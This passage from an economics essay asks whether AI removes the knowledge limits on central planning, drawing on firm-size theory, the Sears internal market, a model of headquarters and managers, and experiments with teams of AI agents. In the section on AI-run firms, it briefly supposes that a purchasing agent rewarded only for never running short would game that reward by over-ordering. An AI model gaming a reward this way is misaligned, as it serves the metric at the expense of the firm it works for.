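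The discount chain Kmart opened its first shops in the same year as Walmart and also planned internally, but it went bankrupt forty years later. Judging planning by Walmart alone leaves out the firms that planned and failed. When Kmart chose the wrong stock, its customers could shop elsewhere, but a national planner's customers would have no alternative.

### A firm that owns all its suppliers

The American economist Murray Rothbard used the problem of prices to explain what limits the size of firms. Suppose an oil company pumps crude at a cost of £50 a barrel and turns it into fuel worth £58 after refining costs. It makes £8 a barrel, but if outsiders pay £60 for crude, it would make £10 by selling the crude unrefined. When the accountants charge the refinery the outside price, they find it loses £2 a barrel.

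If the company bought every oil well and refinery in the world, crude would have no outside price. Its managers could cope with one missing price by asking their plastics factory what another barrel would be worth there, much as Heal's planner asks firms about electricity. But the factory's answer depends on the prices of chemicals, machines and transport. If the company owned all of those industries too, those prices would also have to be estimated, and every estimate would depend on other estimates.

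According to the blog post *Rothbard on size of firms* (2010), Rothbard concluded that a free market would always stop well short of "One Big Firm" because such a firm would lose the ability to calculate. Klein (1996), in *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization*, develops this into a general theory. He argues that anybody who uses a machine or material with no market price faces the difficulty Mises described, so Mises's point was never mainly about socialism.

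FEE's *Economic Calculation in the Corporate Commonwealth* (2007) argues that a firm's difficulty in calculating depends on the share of its inputs that have no outside price. The volume of data has nothing to do with it, so this differs from the claim that the knowledge needed outgrows what a centre can take in. By the essay's reasoning, a chain with two million workers could calculate easily, while a much smaller company that made all its own unusual materials could not.

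Firms do cope with some missing prices. Reiter (1999), in *Coordination of Economic Activity*, describes a tractor maker that needs a transmission designed for its own tractor. No market for that part exists, so the maker and its supplier deal directly. They can still compare the cost of the whole tractor with what farmers pay for it. Rothbard's limit probably binds only when a company has absorbed most of an industry and its alternatives, and few companies get that far because Coase's costs usually stop them earlier.

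Reiter also warns against assuming that planning stops at a firm's boundary. Another tractor maker might make its own transmissions, and both companies could coordinate deliveries in the same way. He constructs an example in which parts have to arrive just in time. Prices that balance supply and demand exist, but they can't ensure that the right parts arrive at the right moment, whereas direct messages between the producers can. Walmart's suppliers are separate companies, but they take part in a shared plan by watching its sales and planning their deliveries accordingly.

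### Sears and its internal market

A firm that finds internal planning costly could try using prices internally instead. The American retailer Sears did this under its chairman Edward Lampert, an admirer of Ayn Rand. *Failing to Plan* (Rozworski and Phillips, 2019), another excerpt from their book, describes the results, drawing on the journalist Mina Kimes's interviews with some forty former executives.

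Lampert split Sears into thirty, and later forty, units, each with its own president and profit account. A unit that wanted help from the computing department had to sign a contract with it or hire an outsider. The appliance unit paid the branding unit a fee whenever it sold Kenmore, the company's own brand, so it began giving rival brands better positions. Units fought over space in the weekly advertising leaflet, and one Mother's Day edition had a boys' motorbike on the cover. Sears lost $10.4 billion between 2011 and 2016.

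The Kenmore case shows how a bad internal price can hurt a firm. Suppose a Kenmore fridge earns Sears $100, but the appliance unit has to hand over $40 of that to the unit that owns the brand. If a rival's fridge earns $70, the appliance unit does better by selling the rival's, and Sears earns $30 less. Putting the brand on one more fridge costs almost nothing, so the fee should have been close to zero. In an open market, a brand owner who charged too much would lose business and might lower the fee. At Sears, both units could make their own results look better at the company's expense.

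Rozworski and Phillips ask whether society is also an organisation that would suffer from competition between its parts. Sears is weak evidence for that, because the company was already stagnating when Lampert bought it, faced competition from Walmart and Amazon, and spent less than 1 per cent of its revenue on its shops and equipment. A society also has no single profit figure from which everybody could see what the whole is trying to achieve. Still, the episode fits Coase's argument well, since it brought back the haggling that a firm exists to avoid.

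### How fast do planning costs grow?

Large firms are good evidence against some versions of the growth claim. Imagine a shop with 20 employees who each spend one minute a day coordinating with the others. Walmart, with 2.1 million employees, has 105,000 times as many people. If the total time spent on coordination grew as the square of the number of employees, each Walmart employee would need 105,000 minutes a day, or 1,750 hours, which is impossible.

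A milder increase would be hard to detect. If total planning time grew as the number of employees to the power 1.2, each Walmart employee would spend about 10 minutes a day on planning, and each worker in an economy of 160 million would spend about 24. So even if planning work grows somewhat faster than the workforce, a very large organisation may still be able to do it, provided that the extra work resembles the old.

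That condition is the weak point in any argument that a national plan could work because Walmart's planning does. Firms choose which activities to add, and Coase's theory predicts that they add the ones that are cheapest to organise. Another shop of the same kind is likely to be one of these. The computer rules that set one cookie shop's baking times also worked for the next, at little extra cost. Nobody observes what it would have cost Walmart to run its suppliers' factories, the mines that supply the factories, and the schools that its employees' children attend.

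Canbäck's view that no firm had succeeded for long in many markets with a diverse range of products is too sweeping, since Siemens has sold very different kinds of equipment for more than a century. But if variety does add to the work of planning faster than size does, that would match the Soviet record, where planners had less trouble with cement and electricity than with shoes. To test this, researchers would need to compare how much time managers spend on coordination in firms of similar size, some selling much the same thing everywhere and others making many different goods from shared materials and equipment.

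## Does artificial intelligence remove the limit?

AI can greatly increase how much information a central authority can handle, but it probably doesn't remove the limit. It can read and interpret reports that officials once had to study one by one, and it can learn some skills that people never wrote down. But experiments with groups of AI agents suggest that combining what many agents know still takes considerable resources. Firms and households use AI too, which gives a planner more to keep track of.

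### Headquarters and its managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the most detailed account of why AI might favour central control. Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, for example a café chain and the people who run its cafés. Either headquarters owns all the cafés or each manager owns one. Everybody then decides how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they divide the proceeds.

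Ownership matters because it determines what each side could do without the other. A manager who owns her café can keep running it if she falls out with the chain, so she benefits from learning local tastes either way. If headquarters owns the café, she would leave with nothing, so she has less reason to learn them.

The result depends on the coordination gain, λ, and local autonomy, α. λ is how many times as much a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs the cafés together. α is the share of her effort's value that she could still get without headquarters. With two managers, central ownership is better whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

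Local knowledge can still favour decentralised ownership. Suppose nobody can run a café profitably without knowing the neighbourhood, and the manager can't pass that knowledge on. The café is then worth nothing to headquarters without its manager, and she has less incentive to learn if headquarters owns it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that the managers should own the cafés in this case, which is their version of Hayek's argument.

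They think AI weakens the argument in two ways. One is codification, which turns what people know into records that others can store and copy. Software can read scanned archives, learn from transcripts of experts at work, and find signs of fraud that people had missed. If headquarters can acquire the manager's knowledge along with her café, the earlier condition, λ > 1 + 3α, applies again.

The other is processing capacity. Suppose headquarters can consider only K of the N cafés before it has to decide, and gets the coordination gain only for those. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

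λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The table assumes that α is 0.2.

| Cafés (N) | Cafés headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 5 | 24 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.20 |

If K stays at 5 while the chain grows from 10 cafés to 100, the gain from coordination has to be about ten times as large. If K grows as fast as the number of cafés, N, the required gain hardly changes. To remove the limit, AI therefore has to keep raising K as the organisation grows, because a single large improvement only moves the limit further out.

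This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it is based only on the managers' incentives. Headquarters also works harder when it owns more, so central ownership may be better even when λ is lower than this. The model also covers only the cases in which headquarters owns everything or nothing. If K is 5, a hundred cafés could form twenty chains of five, and by the same formula each chain would need a λ of only 1.3. A low K may therefore limit the size of each firm without preventing central control inside it, much as Coase's costs do.

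The model also keeps λ the same however many cafés headquarters coordinates, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit is a strong assumption. If a café gains mainly from coordinating with its bakery and a few neighbouring branches, a chain can get most of the benefit while it is still small. One plan for a whole economy would be justified only if the gain kept growing as ever more distant businesses joined.

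### What might stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several reasons why some decisions may stay with people on the spot. AI learns common cases well but can fail on those that are rare in its data. Some signals, such as a customer's tone of voice, are hard to record. Laws on privacy, competition and professional licences may keep decisions separate, and people may want a human judge or doctor.

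Distance matters even if AI makes every decision. A rover on Mars has to act alone because signals take minutes to arrive. On Earth, a signal crosses 4,000 km of optical fibre in about a fiftieth of a second, which is too slow for some automated trading but fast enough to plan next week's shoe deliveries. Contracts between machines would also be incomplete, because nobody can list everything that might happen, so a local AI agent may need the authority to deal with surprises. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

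In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could also spread control more widely. Headquarters has tacit knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains, while a franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI can copy a local manager's knowledge to headquarters, it can also copy headquarters' skills to the manager. A restaurant owner with a good AI model could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does.

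In the model, this raises α, because managers can do more without headquarters. With ten cafés that headquarters can process in full, increasing α from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the required λ from 1.24 to about 2. The net effect of AI therefore depends on whether it improves central coordination more than it improves what people can do alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that headquarters' knowledge could move outwards, but still expect centralisation where businesses depend strongly on each other.

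Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. He points to platforms such as Shopify, which provide logistics and payment tools to small sellers who still run their own businesses. This is a good reason to doubt that AI must produce larger firms, although a platform that sets the fees and ranks the products has considerable central power over its sellers.

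### How much can one model take in?

A language model's context is the text it can consider at once, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the context of leading models in 2025 at 200,000 to 1 million tokens, or a few hundred to a couple of thousand pages. They compare this with an estimate that people can consciously process only about 60 bits a second.

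A context of a million tokens is tiny compared with the data of an economy. If each figure in the Soviet example takes ten tokens, enough to name the product and the input and give the amount, the 12 million weekly corrections would fill 120 such contexts. The table of 1.2 billion recipe figures would fill 12,000, and a table with a thousand places for each product would fill 12 million.

A planner wouldn't need to use a language model this way, because a database can store the figures and the software that solves linear programmes can work on billions of them. The planner would need the language model for whatever these programs can't interpret, such as a letter from a factory explaining why its new alloy keeps cracking. A model can also search a large archive and read only the relevant parts.

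A planner could afford to have AI interpret every correction. If a model used 10,000 tokens to work out what one correction means for the plan, a week's corrections would take 120 billion tokens, or $1.2 million at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The 25,000 officials in the earlier example would cost $25 million a week if each earned $1,000 a week. AI may therefore do this work much more cheaply, and a planner who needed more capacity could run more copies of the model.

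Those copies would still have to agree on a plan. If one copy sends the last 500 tonnes of steel to a shipyard and another sends the same steel to a railway, something has to find the conflict and settle it. A shared database would catch this conflict, because both copies would draw on the same recorded stock. A conflict is harder to catch when the copies have made different guesses about whether a new port will open next year.

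### Teams of AI agents

AI agents are programs that use AI models to take a series of actions, such as searching the web or editing files. Researchers have started measuring what is lost when several agents divide the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Their six sets of tasks included financial analysis, web research, programming and a planning game. Every team had the same total reasoning budget as a single agent.

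They compared four kinds of team with the single agent. Agents in independent teams worked separately, and a program joined their answers. Centralised teams had a coordinator that handed out the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, all the agents exchanged messages with each other. Hybrid teams had a coordinator and some direct messages between agents. A turn in the table is one round of reasoning and response.

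| Structure | Tasks solved | Average turns | Extra turns compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | None |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% |

The effect of using teams varied widely by task. In financial analysis, centralised teams scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent, because separate agents could study a company's filings, the news and its operations at the same time. Decentralised teams scored 74.5 per cent higher. In the planning game, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39 and 70 per cent. One team split finding a recipe, checking the stock and making the item among three agents, although a single agent could do all of it in three quick steps.

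The coordinator did help to contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated that coordination failures caused 17.2 times the single agent's level of extra work in independent teams, but 4.4 times in centralised ones. The effect on results was much smaller, with teams failing at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate. Their most robust finding was that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, which suggests that better models may make teams less useful for any given task.

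The number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.72. On this curve, doubling a team multiplies its turns by about 3.3, and a team of ten needs 157 turns, compared with 7.2 for one agent. This lies between linear growth and the quadratic growth that Polanyi assumed. The result is weak evidence about an economy because the curve mixes different team structures and most of the teams were very small. Separate tests went up to only nine agents. Because the budget was fixed, each agent could also do less reasoning as the team grew, whereas a planner could pay for more.

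*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger teams on problems closer to Hayek's. It divided each problem's data among 2 to 100 agents, so that no agent had all of it, and let the agents choose what to send each other. For comparison, it also gave all the data to one agent. Some problems, such as finding the largest number on any agent's list, needed only a short report from each agent. Others, such as sorting all the numbers, could require every agent to receive information about all the other agents' data.

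DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models they tested, got the right answer only 36.9 per cent of the time on average. Its success rate was 62 per cent on problems that needed short reports and 12 per cent on those that could involve every agent's data. In teams of 50 or more, no agent solved any problem of the second kind, while success on the first kind stayed above 40 per cent even with 100 agents. The agents received most of the information but often failed to combine it correctly. Even in teams of two, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded 15 to 49 per cent less often than a single agent did.

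The agent with all the data had a clear advantage, which supports central control as long as the data fit in one agent's context. But the experiment is a poor guide to markets, because the agents had no prices and could not profit from noticing what others had missed. A conventional program could solve all of these problems exactly. The models tested combined information badly, though stronger models released since may do better.

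In experiments with 4 to 256 AI agents, teams with a central coordinator did less well than teams whose agents chose their own roles (Dochkina, 2026, *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*). The coordinator studied the task and assigned everyone a role. In the other teams, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each read the finished work of those before it, then chose its role. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, another AI model scored the fixed-order teams' work 0.875 out of 1 and the coordinated teams' work 0.767. Two other models gave similar gaps.

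Complete freedom did not work well either. In a smaller test with eight agents, the fixed-order teams scored 0.724 and the coordinator's teams 0.640. Teams whose agents all chose their roles at once scored only 0.503, because several agents often chose the same role. Seeing finished work instead of plans or intentions seems to have helped the agents. But working in order takes time, because the sixteenth agent has to wait for the other fifteen.

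Dochkina also found no loss of quality when teams grew from 64 to 256 agents. But the tasks were the easiest kind, and about 45 per cent of the agents in the largest teams chose to do nothing. Since the tasks needed at most about 140 agents, the test can't show what happens when 256 have to cooperate.

In two other studies, the results also depended heavily on the task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams that divided up the work themselves sent more messages and spent more time idle than teams with tasks assigned in advance. This overhead often grew with team size. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) examined arrangements between full central control and full delegation, and found that the kind of task and what agents remembered from earlier work mattered more than the amount of delegation.

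### Firms run by AI

These experiments suggest that an AI-run firm would give one capable agent as much as possible of a task whose parts are closely connected, and add others for work that divides cleanly, as financial research did. A chain of shops might resemble Garicano's hierarchy, with one agent for each shop that reports to a regional agent only when something unusual happens.

The agents might still pursue the wrong goals. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the reward a designer gives an AI system with an employment contract. Neither can cover every situation. If a firm rewards a purchasing agent only for never running out of parts, the agent may order far too many, as Soviet factories did. Replacing managers with AI therefore doesn't automatically end padded requests.

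Firms that run many copies of one model might also lose the benefit of independent judgements. If ten copies all made the same judgement, an unusual idea would have no better chance than with one committee, and a worse chance than with the ten independent committees in the earlier example. A planner could use different models with different instructions and data, but they would disagree more often, and somebody would have to decide how much money each could spend on its own judgement.

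Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe an early trial in which the AI company Anthropic let its model make all the main decisions for a small shop. The shop made no profit, and some of the model's choices were comically bad. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think a future version could do much better. But a successful shop would show only that AI can replace a manager, because the shop would still buy its stock at market prices and compete for customers.

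### The dispute of 2026

In 2023 the economist Daron Acemoglu asked in a newspaper column, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, whether AI had changed the terms of Hayek's argument. The column describes how generative AI can absorb, organise and interpret data on a massive scale. But Acemoglu (2023) doubted that AI would be able to do the market's computing, and worried more about the concentration of power. Brynjolfsson also warned of "extreme concentration" in both the economy and politics, in an email quoted in HotAir's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026).

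Martin Sandbu, a columnist at the Financial Times, argued in August 2026 that AI overturns the debate's assumptions and makes a socialist economy possible, according to INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), a notice from a network that promotes democratic planning. He suggested that if AI fulfilled even part of its promise, it could serve the planned economy that was never realistic in the twentieth century, rather than produce the more intense capitalism people usually expect.

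His boldest claim was that AI might predict what people want, and what producers can make at what cost, better than prices can summarise it. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a reply on an economics blog, points out that AI learns much of this from records of market transactions. If AI allocated the goods, those transactions would stop and it would lose that source of information.

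This is a strong objection to a planner who abolishes markets altogether. It is weaker against one who keeps shops and lets people choose what to buy with their wages, as Lange proposed, because sales would still show what people wanted. That planner would mainly lose the prices of machines, factories and companies, the loss Mises stressed in 1920.

The Streetwise Professor blogger also argues that training data ties AI to the past, while machines break and people find better ways to use them every day. But a model can read this morning's reports even if its training ended last year. The more serious problem is that people keep information to themselves. The blogger notes that firms struggle to find out what their employees know, even with accounting systems and pay schemes. AI could help by checking every order and delivery, which Soviet officials couldn't do, but factory managers could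 also use it to write more convincing requests.

Electricity markets show how central computing and private knowledge can work together. In much of the United States, power companies submit offers to a central operator, and buyers submit bids. Offers and bids can vary by place and, in some cases, by five-minute interval. A program then decides which power stations should run. Streetwise Professor compares this to Lange's and Lerner's proposals. The operator does the calculations a planner would do, but it relies on offers from companies that know their own plants and lose money if they misjudge them.

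*AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a reply from the Dutch pension investor APG, accepts that AI may solve today's information problem, such as working out how many shoes people need and who can make them most cheaply. It objects with Hayek's and Kirzner's point about discovery, using the iPhone as its example. Even if AI ran the experiments, somebody would still have to decide which ones to fund.

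Some followers of Mises reject the question of how much a planner can know. In the Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026), the economist Saifedean Ammous argues that Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people because it and its partners own property and can calculate profits, while a minister in a socialist country as small as Estonia could not. If this is right, raising K or C makes no difference. But Amazon's size shows that a centre can handle very large amounts of information, so the comparison counts against the growth claim as well as against socialism.

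The AI company Thinking Machines sides with Hayek. In a statement quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek, it says that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" and concludes that a centralised intelligence would face the same difficulty as a central planner. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* likewise argues that people who think AI has made Hayek's problem obsolete misunderstand what AI models know.

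In *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi question how both sides picture AI. They see a large language model less as a mind than as a "social technology", a way of organising relations among people, as markets and bureaucracies are. A model connects its users with the many people who wrote the text it learned from. On this view, AI gives a planner a new way to draw on what people have already written, but the planner still depends on people to produce knowledge.

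Farrell and Shalizi expect imperfect technology to interact with imperfect institutions in unpredictable ways. Their view fits language models well because these learn from human writing, but it is a weaker fit for AI that learns from sensors or its own experiments. This is one reason they focus on language models.

### More to keep track of

AI can also increase the amount of information a planner needs. *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that greater computing power doesn't make it easier to organise an economy perfectly, because it makes the economy more complex too. Firms and individuals use AI to make decisions, so any AI planner has to allow for the decisions of other AIs, and no single AI is likely to be far enough ahead to predict all the others.

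Suppose AI lets firms offer ten times as many products and change each one ten times as often. The 12 million weekly corrections become 1.2 billion. At 10,000 tokens each, the weekly cost of interpreting them rises from $1.2 million to $120 million. If tokens also become 100 times cheaper, the cost returns to $1.2 million. If they become 1,000 times cheaper, it falls to $120,000. So AI helps the planner only if it lowers the cost of handling each change by a larger factor than it raises the number of changes.

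AI would probably help a central planner more in some industries than in others. Wheat still takes a season to grow, and a cement works needs much the same limestone and fuel whoever does the planning. AI can make such industries easier to track without changing them much. Software, advertising and fashion can change almost as fast as people can think of new versions, so AI could create as much work for the planner there as it saves. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines could increase the number of situations that contracts have to cover.

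The argument that AIs can't predict each other is strongest when a government tries to steer an economy of independent traders. A planner who gives the orders has less need to predict what others will buy and sell. A planner who sets prices by watching stocks doesn't have to predict every trader either, since a shortage shows that the price is too low. But if traders guess how this planner will react, they can buy tin before its price goes up and create the shortage themselves. With AI they could do this in thousands of markets at once, and the planner would have to work out which shortages were real.

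### What to measure

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They suggest testing whether firms that adopt AI move decisions towards the centre, and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated. Most of their evidence for centralisation comes from earlier information technology, so it can't show whether the newest AI has the same effect.

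Firm size is an ambiguous measure of concentration. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as a sign of concentration, while Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralisation. Such a company would be very small by staff and very large by value, so researchers would need to measure both, along with who makes its decisions. They would also need to count such companies, since a thousand competing ones would be very different from a single dominant one.

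The table gives some results that would help to distinguish the two arguments.

| What researchers could measure | If AI centralises control | If AI spreads it |
|---|---|---|
| The largest purchase a local manager may approve alone | Falls after the firm adopts AI | Rises |
| The four largest firms' share of sales | Rises more in industries that use more AI | Falls, or rises no more than elsewhere |
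| Franchise owners who leave to run independent businesses | Fewer | More |

Firms that adopt AI may have been centralising anyway, so a fair test needs a comparison group. Suppose plant managers at firms that adopted AI could approve purchases of up to $50,000 before adoption and $40,000 two years later, while the limit at similar firms without AI fell from $50,000 to $48,000 over the same period. The estimated effect of AI would be a reduction of $8,000, not $10,000. Differences in when AI tools became available might also help to show what caused the change, as differences in telecommunication costs did for Bloom and colleagues.

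The kind of AI matters as well, just as software and data networks had opposite effects in Bloom and colleagues' study. An AI assistant that answers a shop manager's questions might have the opposite effect from one that sends the shop's data to headquarters, even if both use the same model. A study that recorded only whether firms used AI might find no average effect even if each kind had a large one.

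To test the growth claim, researchers would need to measure how many local decisions headquarters makes each week, how old its information is when it decides, and how much it spends on computing and staff for those decisions. They could then compare firms of different sizes. If the cost per decision stays flat as firms with varied products grow, AI is raising K as fast as N grows. If the cost rises with size even at firms that use the best models, AI has raised the limit without removing it.
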